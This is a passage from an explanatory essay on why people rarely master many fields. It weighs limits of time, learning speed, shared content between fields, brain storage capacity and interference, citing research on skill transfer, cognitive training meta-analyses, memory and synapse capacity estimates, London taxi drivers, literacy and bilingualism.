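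People who learn quickly in general may also use that advantage to go further in one field. A long-running American study followed more than 2,300 people who had scored in the top 1% on a standard test by the age of thirteen. Those at the 99.9th percentile were about five times as likely as those at the 99.1st to publish in a scientific or technical journal, and about three times as likely to receive a patent. These figures measure achievement, not the number of fields in which people became expert.

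Mastering one field doesn't seem to make people faster learners in general. Ullén and colleagues describe a study of Swedish twins in which those who had practised music more had slightly higher IQs, a correlation of 0.15. The link disappeared when the researchers compared identical twins who had practised different amounts. Practice therefore probably didn't raise IQ, and the same genes and family backgrounds seem to have contributed to both more practice and higher IQ.

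### A limit that everyone shares

Studies of individual differences can't detect a limit that everyone shares equally. If everyone learned at the same speed, speed wouldn't explain why some people master more fields than others, but it could still be what stops all of us from mastering ten.

Implicit learning means picking up regularities without trying to and without being able to say what they are. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* reports four experiments on implicitly learning sequences of movements. Everyone learned, but nobody learned consistently faster than anyone else, even though the same people differed reliably in working memory and processing speed. The experiments used one type of task and may have missed rare cases of unusual talent. Kaufman cites other studies in which implicit learning had little to do with working memory or reasoning,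 and suggests that people may have several general ways of learning.

A chess player who slowly absorbs thousands of patterns is plausibly doing a lot of implicit learning. If so, for most of her 11,000 hours she may be learning at a speed that hardly varies between people, and a clever beginner would save time mainly at the start. Chess itself, rather than the brain, would then seem to set that speed, because nobody has met a person who learns the game ten times faster.

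The hours per field in the time budget depend on how much there is to learn and how fast the brain learns it, so the budget can also take this form:

fields mastered = hours available × speed of learning ÷ amount to learn per field

The number of fields a person can master depends on how many hours they have, how fast they learn, and how much each field requires them to learn. The time account concerns the hours, the machinery account concerns the speed, and the content account concerns the amount to learn, which shrinks if a new field overlaps with fields the person already knows. Doubling the speed has the same effect as doubling the hours, so a shortage of time is partly a limit of the brain's machinery.

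If the brain's machinery is the limit, expertise would stay narrow even if people had far more time to learn. Slow learning alone wouldn't cause this, because a slow learner with several centuries would eventually master many fields unless she forgot as fast as she learned. For expertise to stay narrow, the brain would have to run out of room or lose old skills as it gained new ones. If people generalised too narrowly for one field to help them learn another, each field would take the full time to learn, but this wouldn't limit how many they could master given enough time.

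### How to tell which limit binds

On current evidence, working memory affects breadth mainly through the speed of learning, so it needs no separate test here. Interference does need one, because it can be a sign that a brain or network is full, but it can also occur when there is spare capacity, if new learning alters the connections that held the old skill.

| If the limit is | With far more hours, a person would | The observation that would show it |
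|---|---|---|
| Speed of learning | master more fields, in proportion to the hours | people who learn twice as fast master about twice as many fields and keep the old ones |
| Capacity | reach a ceiling, however much upkeep she did | past some point, each new field costs as much old skill as it adds, whichever fields she combines |
| Interference | master more fields, if they were different enough | a new field damages similar fields more than unrelated ones |
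| Forming of generalisations | master more fields, but start each one from scratch | a different learner, given the same examples, carries skill from one field to another |

The first test is harder than it sounds because it requires a count of how many fields people have mastered, and quick learners who want to master several. If quick learners have other reasons to stay in one field, those reasons could hide the effect completely.

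Loss of old skill is also hard to interpret, because people get rusty without practice. Suppose a cardiologist takes five years off to study law and comes back a worse cardiologist. To tell whether studying law contributed, we would have to compare her with a colleague who spent the same five years sailing. If both had declined equally, the cause would be lack of practice, and the remedy would be more hours. If she had declined more, the new learning would have done some of the damage. Greater damage from studying a neighbouring branch of medicine than from studying law would suggest that new knowledge interferes with similar old knowledge, while equal damage from any equally large body of knowledge would suggest that she was running out of capacity.

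Neural networks allow a cleaner version of this test because developers can change their size. If a network loses its skill at chess when it learns law, developers can train a larger network on the two subjects in the same order, or train one of the original size on chess and legal examples mixed together. If the smaller network keeps both skills when the examples are mixed, it had enough capacity all along. If only the larger network can hold both, capacity was the limit.

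Chess masters' trouble with mirrored positions could come from a limit in how the brain generalises or from a lack of common patterns to learn, and studying people alone can't show which. If a non-human learner trained on the same games and recognised the original and mirrored positions equally well, that would show the common pattern was there to find. If no learner of any kind could carry skill from chess to cardiology, the more likely explanation would be that the two fields have almost nothing in common.

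## The case that fields share too little

Chess and cardiology have little in common, but the content account needs a way to measure how little. Without one, its supporters could explain any result by inferring how much two fields share from whether skill carried over between them. The National Academies' *Transfer*, a review of research on training, calls this reasoning circular. Psychologists have tried to avoid it by listing what two tasks share before anyone practises them.

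### Counting shared rules

Thorndike and his colleague Robert Woodworth argued in 1901 that practice at one task helps with another only if the two have elements in common. They were attacking the belief that subjects like Latin and geometry strengthen the whole mind. In one experiment, people practised estimating the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They got better at it, but nearly all improved less on other shapes. Some also judged one area reliably better than another only a square centimetre larger.

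Thorndike never made clear what counted as an element. Singley and Anderson (1985), in *The transfer of text-editing skill*, studied a case where it was possible to be more exact, and they developed the theory further in a book four years later. Their element is the production rule, which pairs a condition with an action. For example, if the goal is to delete a word and the cursor is on it, press a certain key. The researcher writes a set of rules that can carry out each task and counts how many the two sets share:

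predicted transfer = uses of rules already learned ÷ uses of all rules in the new task

Suppose one editing program requires eight rules and another requires five, and three of the rules are the same. If every rule comes up equally often, someone who knows the first program already knows 3 ÷ 5, or 60%, of what the second requires. Someone who knows only the second knows 3 ÷ 8, or 38%, of what the first requires, because the first has more unfamiliar rules. Suppose instead that the second program's two unfamiliar rules come up twice as often as the others. Then only three of every seven rule uses are familiar to someone who knows the first program, and the prediction falls from 60% to 3 ÷ 7, or 43%.

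Singley and Anderson's learners had never used a computer. They first learned one or two line editors, where the user types commands to change a line of text, and then a screen editor, where the user moves a cursor around the page. Experience with a line editor helped them work faster on the screen editor, with fewer keystrokes and fewer errors left in the text. The later version of the theory covered three editors with 107 rules, and according to the National Academies review, the data strongly supported the theory's predictions.

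In *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*, Taatgen (2013) thinks shared rules are too large to be the real elements of skill. Between line editors and the screen editor, they predicted 33% transfer, but people showed 62%. His own theory breaks the rules into tiny steps, such as comparing two pieces of information, that are the same whatever the information is about. This fits the editing data better. It also allows two tasks with nothing visible in common to share a pattern of steps, which makes far transfer possible. The danger is that almost any two tasks will overlap if the elements are small enough.

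Such a count would be difficult for cardiology and contract law because describing them would take an enormous number of rules. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect little transfer between whole fields, but no estimate of how much.

### Ideas carry over better than habits

Computer programming shows which parts of a skill carry over. *Transfer of Skills Among Programming Languages* (Anderson, 1995) describes students who learned two of the languages LISP, Prolog and Pascal, one after the other. The rules for writing code were completely different in each language, so the theory that skills transfer through shared rules predicted no transfer, and learning one language saved the students little or no time in writing the next. Students who had learned Prolog did read the instructions for LISP faster, but only the passages about ideas that the two languages share, such as variables and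 lists.

Anderson explains the difference by distinguishing facts people can state from procedures they have practised. Facts are slow to use but apply widely, while procedures are fast but narrow. Most of an expert's years of practice presumably go into procedures. Taatgen suggests that the basics of Latin may help a great deal with other languages, and that the overlap shrinks as skills become more specific, though he says the evidence for this is limited. If he is right, a cardiologist who takes up law will get most of the benefit of her medical training early on, and the later stages of learning law will take her about as long as they take anyone else.

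Practice can also make a skill narrower. In an experiment described in the National Academies review, Logan and Klapp had people check sums such as A + 2 = C, using ten letters, for twelve sessions of nearly 500 problems. At first, each extra step along the alphabet added about half a second to the time people took to answer. By the end it added less than a twentieth of a second, apparently because they had memorised the answers instead of counting. With ten new letters, they were almost as slow as at the start. Similarly, SF's memory for digits had not carried over to consonants.

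Sometimes, though, transfer is complete. In another experiment in the same review, people who spoke English and German said a sentence twelve times, as fast as they could, and by the end it took them about two seconds. They then said it in the other language just as fast, even though the words and mouth movements were different. They had been pronouncing both languages for years, so only the sentence's meaning was new to them, and that was the same in both. How different two tasks are for someone therefore depends partly on what else that person can already do.

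### Specialists inside one field

Skill can be specific even within a single field. Most serious chess players specialise in a few openings, the standard sequences of first moves, and each opening tends to lead to its own kinds of position. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, tested experts of similar overall strength on positions from openings they played and openings they didn't. On their own openings, the experts remembered positions and solved problems about as well as players one standard deviation stronger, which is roughly the difference between a master and a grandmaster.

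In familiar openings, the experts also examined fewer moves and followed each one further ahead than they did in unfamiliar openings. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the search for general problem-solving strategies to teach future experts is unlikely to succeed.

This is good evidence that much of chess skill consists of knowledge about particular positions. But a grandmaster who plays like a master outside his own openings still beats nearly everyone, so most of his skill must apply to chess in general. If cardiology and law overlapped as much as two chess openings do, people skilled in both would be common.

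Programmers can be specialised even within one language. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, describe an experiment in which some people practised working out what LISP code would do and others practised writing code to produce a given result. Each group was much better at the skill it had practised. A later study found the same difference, but also some transfer from one skill to the other.

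### What happened when researchers tried to train the whole mind

Over the past few decades, researchers have tried to produce far transfer. Some trained people's working memory with demanding exercises, and others taught chess, music or video games. Working memory seemed a promising target because people with more of it tend to reason better and do better at school and work. If training increased it, people should have improved at many other tasks.

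*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined fourteen earlier meta-analyses covering 21,968 people. The effect sizes in the table show how much more the trained groups improved than the control groups, in standard deviations. An effect of 0.30 would lift an average person above about 62% of untrained people.

| Model | Training | Tests | Samples | All studies | Corrected for publication bias | Active controls only | Active controls, corrected |
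|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working memory | Other memory tasks (near transfer) | 99 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 2 | Working memory | Reasoning, speed, language and similar (far transfer) | 119 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 3 | Working memory, video games, music, chess, and games that combine exercise with mental tasks | As in model 2 | 233 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

People may do better on a test simply because they expect their training to have helped, so an active control group does some other engaging and demanding activity. Publication bias arises because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and small studies need a large effect to count as having found one. The correction mostly works by measuring how much the effects grow as studies become less precise, then estimating what a perfectly precise study would find.

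After both precautions, only near transfer still showed an effect. The choice of correction involved some judgement, because where the far-transfer data gave no good evidence of a positive effect, Sala and colleagues generally used the estimate closest to zero, which favours a finding of zero. But in the studies with active controls, the far-transfer effect was only 0.03 or 0.04 before any correction, so their conclusion hardly depends on this choice. The evidence on chess is much thinner than the rest, with only nine qualifying studies, of which only three had active controls.

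Even the near transfer may not reflect an increase in working memory. People trained on one memory task may simply learn methods that suit other memory tasks. Sala and colleagues favour this explanation because a real increase should have improved reasoning too. Children gained much more than adults (0.49 against 0.14 with both precautions), perhaps because they learn new skills faster.

Some studies report far transfer, which defenders of training take as a sign that certain programmes work. Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, reply that the results of small studies will vary even when they all measure the same thing. In an example they borrow, a computer generated 30 imaginary studies, averaging 40 people each, by drawing at random from a population in which the correlation was 0.33. The studies' correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, and it was easy to find patterns in them. Chance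 was also enough to explain the differences in far transfer between training programmes.

### The dispute over music

Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, think music is an exception. They reanalysed a later meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet, which covered 54 studies of music training in children. Sala and Gobet found an overall effect of 0.184 on general cognitive and academic skills, but only 0.056 in studies with active controls.

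Their main objection is that, in several studies, those active control groups practised picking out the sounds in words, and the researchers then tested both groups on that skill. The music group therefore needed far transfer to match the control group's near transfer. Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 such comparisons, then excluded studies that hadn't tested the children before training and seven unusually influential results. This left an effect of 0.234. Two other recent meta-analyses found 0.26 and 0.28.

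Bigand and Tillmann are right that the comparison was unfair, and they point out that the 2019 analysis has the same problem. In the comparisons they removed, the children who had learned music did about as well as those who had practised the tested skill directly, though this rests on only eight studies. However, the 0.234 figure combines active controls with groups that did nothing comparable, so some of it could still be a placebo effect. Bigand and Tillmann found no significant difference between the two kinds of control, but that doesn't show that there is none. It therefore seems an open question whether music has a small general benefit. An effect of 0.234 would raise an average child to about the 59th percentile. That is worth having from an enjoyable hobby, but the child would still have to learn nearly all of a second field.

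### The fields or the learner

Sala and colleagues call the failure of trained skills to generalise "an invariant of human cognition", though they acknowledge that their results strictly apply only to the people and programmes studied. The phrase suggests that the cause lies in the human mind, whereas the theory of common elements attributes the failure to the tasks. Sala and colleagues also say there is no clear reason why learning Latin sentence structure should help anyone with calculus. If the tasks have too little in common, any learner, human or not, would fail to transfer skills between them.

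Part of the result follows from the definitions. Transfer counts as far only when two tasks share little, so on the theory of common elements, far transfer has to be rare. The working-memory studies are more informative, because training could have enlarged a capacity that all the tests draw on. It didn't, which suggests that a few weeks of exercises can't improve that capacity.

Experiments on analogy provide better evidence that the learner is sometimes at fault. Gick and Holyoak told people a story about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army into small groups, because a large force would set off explosives. They then asked how a surgeon could destroy a stomach tumour with radiation without burning the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to send in several weak rays from different directions. Taatgen recounts that only a few people used the story. According to the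 National Academies review, though, transfer in this kind of experiment was rare only when nobody hinted that the story was relevant. The two problems shared a useful idea that people could apply, but most didn't notice it without a hint.

Two fields may therefore share more than their experts use. A lawyer and a cardiologist may both know the same good method for weighing conflicting evidence without recognising it in each other's work. They might need a teacher who knows both fields to point it out.

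People can also pick up a common principle without noticing. Taatgen describes a study by Day and Goldstone in which people learned to control a ball swinging between two elastic bands, and then had to stabilise the population of a city. Both tasks followed the same principle, and practice with the ball helped people with the city. Day and Goldstone thought people had reused part of their mental model of the ball without consciously comparing the two tasks.

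### Transfer over years

Cognitive training usually lasts weeks or months, while the average chess master in Argentina had put in 11,053 hours. A few weeks of chess lessons can't show what twenty years of chess would do. Sala and colleagues reply that years of schooling have only a modest effect on general ability, so a short course could hardly do more. The comparison of identical twins also suggests that years of music practice don't raise IQ. Long practice at one thing therefore probably doesn't greatly improve the mind in general. But an expert could bring something useful to a second field without scoring higher on an IQ test.

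Graduate training offers one example that lasts longer. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) gave graduate students everyday problems that called for statistical reasoning. Students of psychology and medicine improved during their training, while students of law and chemistry did not. This transfer from the classroom to ordinary life seems to contradict any flat claim that skills never generalise, but it fits the theory of common elements well, because psychologists and doctors learn to reason about uncertain evidence as part of their training. A rule about small samples applies to restaurants as well as to hospital patients, whereas little of what a chess master knows applies so widely.

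Most experiments on transfer ask people to solve a new problem at once and without help. Bransford and Schwartz objected to this method and proposed measuring how quickly people learn something new when they can study it. Thorndike and Woodworth had already acknowledged in 1901 that practicing one ability might not improve a second but might still help people improve at the second faster. The students who had learned Prolog, for example, read about LISP more quickly but wrote code no faster, so a test of coding alone would have missed the benefit.

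Their measure is also the right one for judging how many fields a person can master. To apply it, researchers would have to follow experts as they learn a second field and compare them with equally able people starting their first.

### What more time would bring

The 63,000 hours in the time budget are enough to learn 5.7 fields if the fields don't overlap. They would be enough for 6.2 if a person already knew a tenth of each new field from her earlier ones, and for 10.4 if she knew half. At one hour a day for 45 years, she would have time for fewer than two fields even if she already knew half of the second. So for most people, a lack of shared content makes a second field slower to learn, but they would probably run out of time even if fields shared more.

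If the content account is right, more time would let people learn more separate skills but not a general one. At four hours a day, the woman who stays thirty for two centuries could learn about 25 fields if she spent no time keeping up the earlier ones, but the last would take her as long as the first. If it took her only half as long, she would have learned something in the first 24 that carried over.

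## Whether the brain runs out of room

A person could learn twenty-five fields in two centuries only if one brain could hold them all. The calculations so far have ignored this limit. The maximum number of fields is the brain's storage capacity divided by the storage each field needs. Researchers have estimated, in bits, both how much people store and how much their brains could store. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so picking one item out of eight takes three bits. Eight bits make a byte.

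### What people remember

The best-known estimate of an adult's whole memory is about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, reached it in several ways, partly from the rates at which people take in and lose information. As Merkle (1988) explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, Landauer took experiments in which people had studied pictures, words, sentences or snatches of music, and compared their test scores with those of people who had never seen or heard the material. He converted the difference into bits and divided by the study time, which always gave a rate close to two bits per second.

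A person who stored two bits per second for sixteen waking hours a day would accumulate about 3 billion bits over seventy years, before any forgetting. Merkle thinks the estimate is probably right only to within a factor of ten, and it leaves out physical skills such as riding a bicycle.

People are especially good at remembering pictures. Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008), in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, showed 14 people photographs of 2,500 objects for three seconds each, over five and a half hours. Afterwards the viewers saw pairs of pictures and chose the one they had seen before. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The viewers were right 92% of the time when the other picture showed a different kind of object, 88% when it showed another object of the same kind, and 87% when it showed the same object in a different state or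 pose.

To turn these scores into bits, Brady and colleagues adapted a model of Landauer's, in which memory gives each picture a random code and mistakes happen when two pictures get the same code, which is less likely with longer codes. A score of about 92% requires 13.8 bits per picture, and remembering which object it was and in what state takes another four. At 17.8 bits each, 2,500 pictures take 44,500 bits, or less than six kilobytes. Spread over the whole session, that is 2.2 bits per second. This is close to Landauer's rate, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the method is largely his. The length of the code also doesn't depend on what is in the picture, so a coloured letter takes as many bits as a landscape. Brady and colleagues say their figure is not the true capacity of visual memory.

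Nobody in the experiment seemed to be near a limit. In an older experiment with 10,000 pictures, people recognised 83% of them according to Brady and colleagues, or more than 90% according to the review *Visual memory*. The review concludes that there appears to be no limit, which is too strong, because an experiment that never reaches a limit can't show that none exists. Brady and colleagues had also deliberately chosen objects of mostly different kinds so that the memories would not get confused. People might do much worse with 2,500 similar chess positions, but that would be because the memories interfered with one another, not because the brain lacked space.

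A language is a better comparison for a field of expertise, because it takes years to learn and people use it as a skill. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimate that an English speaker's knowledge of the language takes up 12.5 million bits. They assume that the speaker knows 40,000 words and idioms, and that each meaning is a position in a 300-dimensional space, stored with one bit per dimension. Meanings therefore take 12 million bits. Storing how the words and idioms sound takes 400,000 bits, storing how common each one is takes 80,000, and grammar takes fewer than 700.

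The total therefore depends almost entirely on a guess about word meanings, for which there is no accepted theory. Mollica and Piantadosi put the total between 0.8 million and 41 million bits. The lowest figure assumes that children are born with all 40,000 meanings and only have to learn which word goes with which meaning.

Their best guess is about 312 bits per word. If a chess chunk takes as much space to store as a word, a master's 50,000 chunks take up 15.6 million bits, or about two megabytes. The average Argentinian master trained for 11,053 hours, which at Landauer's rate of two bits per second gives a second estimate of about 80 million bits, or ten megabytes. The first estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out the judgement that goes with the patterns, and the second may be too high, because much of the training is repetition. By either estimate, a field seems to need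 roughly as much space as one language or a few.

### What the synapses could hold

Nerve cells pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses, and most neuroscientists think the brain stores memories mainly by changing the strengths of these junctions. How much a synapse can store depends on how finely the brain can set its strength. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured this in cases where one nerve fibre makes two separate contacts with the same branch of another cell. The two synapses have had the same history of signals, so if experience sets their strength precisely, they should be equally strong.

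Bartol and colleagues examined 17 such pairs in tissue from the hippocampus, a brain region that helps form new memories, of three rats. They used the size of a synapse as a stand-in for its strength. Sizes within a pair typically varied by only about 8%, while the largest synapse in the tissue was about 60 times the size of the smallest. To tell two sizes apart reliably, one has to be about 17% larger than the other. It takes 26 steps of 17% to multiply a size by 60, so a synapse can have about 26 distinguishable strengths, which is equivalent to about 4.7 bits of information.

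A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, which gives:

100 trillion synapses × 4.7 bits = 470 trillion bits ≈ 59 terabytes

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, do nearly the same calculation and get about 50 terabytes, several hundred thousand times what Landauer thought an adult remembers.

Zheng and Meister call their figure a vast overestimate of what the brain can hold. They calculated it as if every synapse could take any strength, but most combinations of strengths would not produce a working brain. The brain also needs synapses for seeing, hearing, keeping the body upright and much else, so a lawyer can't use all of them for contract law.

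Stored information also has to be readable. Even an ideal observer would confuse neighbouring strengths among the 26 nearly a third of the time, so calling them "reliably different" was generous. The brain would do worse because a single signal reveals little about a synapse's strength. Many synapses pass on only a fraction of the signals that reach them. If a synapse passes on a tenth, the cell would have to average about 1,300 signals to keep chance from blurring the measurement, which would take 22 minutes at one signal per second. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that counting a synapse's states gives a limit only for an observer who can inspect the synapse directly. A network of cells has to retrieve its memories through its own noisy signals, so it can safely store less.

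However, in the same work, the place where a new synapse grows also counts as stored information. If it could grow in any of 1,000 places, its location would store about ten more bits. Merkle distrusts synapse counts because the brain is highly redundant, but Zheng and Meister find very little evidence that it has duplicate neurons.

The exact discount hardly affects how many fields a person can hold, though. Suppose someone with an ordinary adult's billion bits learns ten more fields at 80 million bits each. She needs 1.8 billion bits in total, which would fit even if she could use only one part in 260,000 of the raw capacity. The usable share may be smaller than that, but nobody has given a good reason to think so.

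Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because the brain has far more hardware than storage alone requires. If so, some of the apparently empty space is in use, and a person who filled it might retain everything but find it harder to think of the right thing when it was needed.

### Ten bits per second

The speed at which people take in information also puts an upper limit on how much they can remember. Zheng and Meister collected measurements of human performance from the past century and found that people act on about ten bits of information per second. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about ten bits per second. The rates for other activities are between 5 and 50 bits per second.

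A hundred years of taking in ten bits per second, day and night, would total about 30 billion bits, or just under four gigabytes. Zheng and Meister conclude that the brain has about ten thousand times as much capacity as it could ever need.

| What the estimate covers | Basis | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 pictured objects | Brady and colleagues' 17.8 bits each | 44,500 | 5.6 kilobytes |
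| A first language | Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess | 12.5 million | 1.6 megabytes |
| A chess master's 50,000 chunks | Same cost per chunk as per word | 15.6 million | 2 megabytes |
| 11,053 hours of chess training | Landauer's two bits per second | 80 million | 10 megabytes |
| Everything an adult remembers | Landauer | about 1 billion | 125 megabytes |
| A century of human behaviour | Zheng and Meister's ten bits per second | about 30 billion | just under 4 gigabytes |
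| All synapses in a brain | Bartol and colleagues' 4.7 bits each | 470 trillion | 59 terabytes |

The figure of four gigabytes is based on how fast people choose between actions that make a difference to a task, not on how much a person learns in a century. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts, because it changes the text, but pressing the same key a little harder does not. A typist can keep up ten bits per second all afternoon and remember nothing of what she typed. Most of the four gigabytes would therefore leave no trace in memory.

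Memory contests come closer to measuring learning, because the contestants have to keep what they take in. The record holder for binary digits memorised 1,467 in five minutes, or about five bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in under thirteen seconds took in 18 bits per second. But the contestants were trying as hard as they could for a few minutes, with methods they had practised for years, and nobody keeps up that effort through a decade of studying a field such as cardiology.

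The brain might also learn things that never show up as choices. The eyes send it about a hundred million bits per second, and years of looking at X-rays presumably tune a radiologist's vision in ways she can't describe. Zheng and Meister doubt that such learning adds much information. They discuss kittens whose visual cortex was rewired by growing up surrounded by vertical stripes. Learning that nearly all lines are close to vertical, they calculate, takes only about two bits. Their reply is fair for simple statistics like this, which are the same all over the visual field, but less convincing for the thousands of particular patterns that an expert learns to see, which matter more here.

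### Plenty of synapses and few seconds

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar comparison in an online question-and-answer session in 2014. He said that the brain has about 10^14 synapses and that people live for about 10^9 seconds (a billion seconds is nearly 32 years), which gives 100,000 synapses for every second of experience. He concluded that people must learn a great deal without a teacher, because only raw perception provides enough information to set so many connections.

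Hinton's conclusion from this mismatch is thus the opposite of Zheng and Meister's. He assumes that experience sets most of the synapses and infers that a lot of information must get into the brain, whereas they argue that little gets in and infer that most of the capacity goes unused. The brain has enough space on either view and, if anything, too little experience to fill it, which would favour lack of time as the explanation.

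Hinton later used the same figures to compare people with chatbots. In an interview with the journalist Scott Pelley, which Digital Scholarship quotes, he said that the biggest chatbots had only about a trillion connections, a hundredth as many as the brain has, yet knew far more than any person. He took this to suggest that a chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

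That may be true, but the comparison doesn't show it, because the chatbots had also read far more. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, for eighty years would get through about 10 billion words, and developers train chatbots on trillions. A person who knows less than a chatbot after reading a thousandth as much, or less, may be learning well. The comparison does show that a trillion connections can hold knowledge of a great many fields, even if each stores only a few bits. Unless the brain uses its synapses about a hundred times less efficiently, it should have room for as much.

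The brain may use its synapses very inefficiently. Training adjusts each of an artificial neural network's parameters according to how much it contributed to an error, and as far as anyone knows, the brain can't do this. A synapse is affected by the activity of the two cells it joins and by some chemical signals, but it probably doesn't receive precise information about how much it contributed to a mistake made elsewhere in the brain. Many synapses may therefore have learned very little and still be close to the roughly random state in which they formed. On this view, the brain has far fewer effective parameters than its 100 trillion synapses.

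One reply is that artificial neural networks also start from random values, and it isn't obvious why brains should be worse at improving on them. The brain also learns in ways most of these networks can't, by growing new connections and pruning a large share of those it had in early childhood. Evolution has also had a very long time to find a good learning procedure.

Bartol and colleagues found that two synapses between the same cells were almost the same size. If synapse strengths were mostly random, the two should have been no more alike than any other pair. Experience therefore seems to set synapses quite precisely, at least in the rat hippocampus. But a synapse can accurately reflect its history without contributing much to a skill, so the brain could still learn inefficiently.

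If human expertise is confined to single fields, the limit is how fast people learn rather than how much the brain can store, and a larger brain of the same kind might not help much.

### When two skills share the same tissue

All of this concerns the brain as a whole, but a skill may depend on one small region, which could fill up while the rest still has room. If so, people who become very good at one skill should get worse at others that use the same region.

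London taxi drivers are the usual example. To get a licence, they spend three or four years learning the layout of some 25,000 streets. In *Navigation-related structural change in the hippocampi of taxi drivers* (2000), Eleanor Maguire and colleagues compared brain scans of 16 drivers with those of 50 other men. The back of the hippocampus was larger in the drivers and the front was smaller, with no difference in total volume. The longer a man had driven, the larger the back and the smaller the front, with correlations of about 0.6 and −0.6. With so few drivers, the true strength of each correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.85.

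The loss of volume seemed to come with a loss of memory. In *London taxi drivers and bus drivers* (2006), Maguire, Woollett and Spiers compared 18 taxi drivers with 17 bus drivers, who also drive around London all day but follow fixed routes. The taxi drivers knew the city's landmarks better but were worse at redrawing a complicated figure from memory some time after copying it.

People with unusual brains may be more likely to become taxi drivers. Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring "the Knowledge" of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, addressed this by scanning 79 trainees at the start of their training. The back of the hippocampus grew in the 39 who qualified, but not in 20 who failed or in 31 people who had never trained. Those who qualified also ended up worse than the untrained group at remembering the figure. The front of the hippocampus did not shrink, so a literal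 trade, in which one part grows at the expense of the other, may take many more years or not happen at all.

Researchers have had trouble finding the link between hippocampal volume and navigation in people who aren't taxi drivers. Weisberg, Newcombe and Chatterjee (2019), in *Everyday taxi drivers*, tested how well 90 young adults learned their way around a virtual town, and those with a larger hippocampus did no better. This doesn't contradict the taxi studies, since none of the participants had trained for years. But the evidence for a trade-off still comes from one extreme occupation and mostly from one research group.

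Reading also seems likely to compete with other abilities for room in the brain. Like chess, writing is too recent for the brain to have evolved a region for it, and a region on the left that responds to written words lies close to regions that respond to faces. Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, of whom 10 couldn't read and 22 had learned only as adults. In better readers, the word region responded much more to writing and slightly less to faces, while the right side of the brain responded more to faces. Face processing seemed to have shifted slightly toward the right side to make room for reading.

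A larger study, *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction* (Hervais-Adelman and colleagues, 2019), did not find the loss in brain scans of adults in India who ranged from illiterate to highly literate. Literacy did not reduce the brain's response to faces or other objects, and in early visual areas it increased the response to things other than text. Even a weaker response in one region would not prove that readers are worse at recognising people. *Does Neuronal Recycling Result in Destructive Competition?* (Van Paridon and colleagues, 2021) tested recognition directly in 97 people with different levels of literacy. The better readers were also better at recognising things, even after allowing for general ability and familiarity with tests.

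Car experts provide the clearest sign of competition, but the competition is temporary. Isabel Gauthier and colleagues (2003), in *Perceptual interference supports a non-modular account of face processing*, showed people alternating faces and cars. The more expert people were about cars, the more the cars interfered with how they processed the faces. Experts apparently process cars partly as everyone processes faces, and have difficulty doing both at once. They may still be able to do each separately, just as someone who can't follow two conversations at once can still follow either one. Some of the overlap in brain scans may also come from attention, because experts find cars interesting. Harel and colleagues (2010), in *Top-down engagement modulates the neural expressions of visual expertise*, found that much of the experts' distinctive response to cars disappeared when their task made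 them attend to something else.

The lasting losses in these studies are small, and the best-supported one, in taxi drivers, affects a kind of memory closely related to the skill they trained. That looks more like interference, or crowding within one region, than the brain running out of room. If so, it may be slightly harder to combine two fields that depend on the same kind of perception, such as reading X-rays and identifying birds, than to combine cardiology with contract law.

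## What happens when people practise more than one field

London's taxi drivers had trained in only one field, so they can't show what happens when a person divides her practice between two. If only time matters, her skill in each field depends on the hours she gives to it, whatever else she practises. After 5,000 hours of chess and 5,000 of law, she should play as well as someone who spent 5,000 hours on chess and the other 5,000 sailing. Interference would make her worse than that, and transfer would make her better:

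skill in a field = skill expected from the hours in that field − interference + transfer

A comparison between people who practise two fields and people who practise one has to match them on hours of practice in a given field, not years, since every account predicts that people who divide the same years between two fields will usually be less skilled in each. If the two groups are equally skilled after the same hours, the result is ambiguous, because a little interference between the fields could cancel out a little transfer.

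The evidence comes from people who have divided their practice between fields outside any experiment, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to thousands of hours of chess and law.

### Two languages

Bilingual speakers are the closest thing to a natural experiment. *The Role of Semantic Diversity in Word Recognition across Aging and Bilingualism* cites an estimate that more than half the world's population speaks two or more languages. Many of them learned these languages as children, without choosing to. A language also seems to take roughly as much memory as a field of expertise.

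Bilinguals tend to be slower than monolinguals to name pictures. They also list fewer members of a category, such as vegetables, and more often have a word on the tip of their tongue. The psychologist Tamar Gollan and her colleagues attribute these differences to divided time. A bilingual talks about as much as anyone else, but in two languages, so she gets less practice with each word.

Other researchers think that the languages compete. *Other Language Proficiency Predicts Unique Variance in Verbal Fluency* gives the example of a Spanish speaker who is trying to list vegetables in English and thinks of a cucumber, but the word "pepino" interferes with recalling the English word.

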